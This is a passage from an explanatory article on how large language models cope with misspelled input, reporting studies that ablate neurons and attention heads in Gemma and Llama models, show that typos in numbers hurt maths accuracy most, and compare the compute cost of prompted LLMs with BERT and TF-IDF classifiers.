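| Gemma 2, 27 billion | one typo | 95% | 94% | 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons hurt the model's performance more than switching off random ones, but it hurt performance on correctly spelled text at least as much as on text with typos. The neurons therefore seem to help the model process words in general. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method can't distinguish neurons that repair a typo from neurons that the typo disturbs.

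There was less evidence for specialised attention heads, the parts of a layer that pass information between pieces of text. The heads that reacted most to typos spread their attention widely over the text. In the two larger Gemma models, switching off these heads did less harm than switching off random ones.

Zhu and colleagues intervened differently, in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solving maths problems. Typos reduced its accuracy from 80% to 42%. Replacing the vectors of about three misspelled pieces per problem with those of similar pieces from the clean text raised accuracy to 52%. Reducing the model's attention to unusual pieces instead lowered accuracy further, by up to 31 points. The model evidently gets useful information from the pieces of a misspelled word, as expected if its layers use them to rebuild the word.

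An LLM can recover a misspelled word only if the rest of the text provides enough clues. When letters were swapped in a number in a maths problem, four models changed from a right to a wrong answer 77% of the time, compared with 33% when the typos were elsewhere. In a more controlled test, typos in the relevant part of a problem lowered scores by 21 points, while similar typos in an irrelevant sentence lowered them by 2.5. Like BERT and bag-of-words models, an LLM is therefore vulnerable to typos in a word that decides the answer and appears only once. Unlike them, it can often infer an ordinary word like "terrible" from its fragments and context, but it can't do this with a number.

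### What tolerance costs

An LLM needs far more computation per text than a small classifier. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 60 times as much as BERT, which has 110 million. The LLM also has more text to process. To sort a seven-word request into 60 categories, a fine-tuned BERT processes only the request, while an LLM must also process the instructions and all 60 labels, unless the software can reuse that work from one request to the next.

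Ganesh and colleagues timed their models on a single V100, an older data-centre graphics processor. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct took 20.8 milliseconds per request and needed 5.8 gigabytes of memory. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was more accurate, took 48.5 milliseconds. At those speeds, a million requests would take about 6 hours with Qwen and 13.5 hours with Mistral. The study did not time BERT or a TF-IDF classifier, but an ordinary processor adds up a TF-IDF classifier's word weights in a small fraction of a millisecond.

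Reasoning before answering takes even more computation, because the model generates its reasoning one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Ganesh and colleagues limited each answer to 20 tokens, and one small DeepSeek model used them all for reasoning and scored zero on the voice-assistant requests. Developers also pay to use commercial models. Walsh and Ivan rescored only 545 of their 26,571 answers to limit this cost.

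A prompted LLM saves the cost of collecting labelled examples, which can outweigh the cost of running it if there are few texts to classify. With enough labelled examples, the small classifier can be cheaper and more accurate. On a standard set of air-travel queries, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 84.6% with five solved examples in the prompt and no added typos. BERT fine-tuned on clean queries from the same collection scored 97.3% with 15% of the words misspelled in the Amazon experiment by Sengupta and colleagues.
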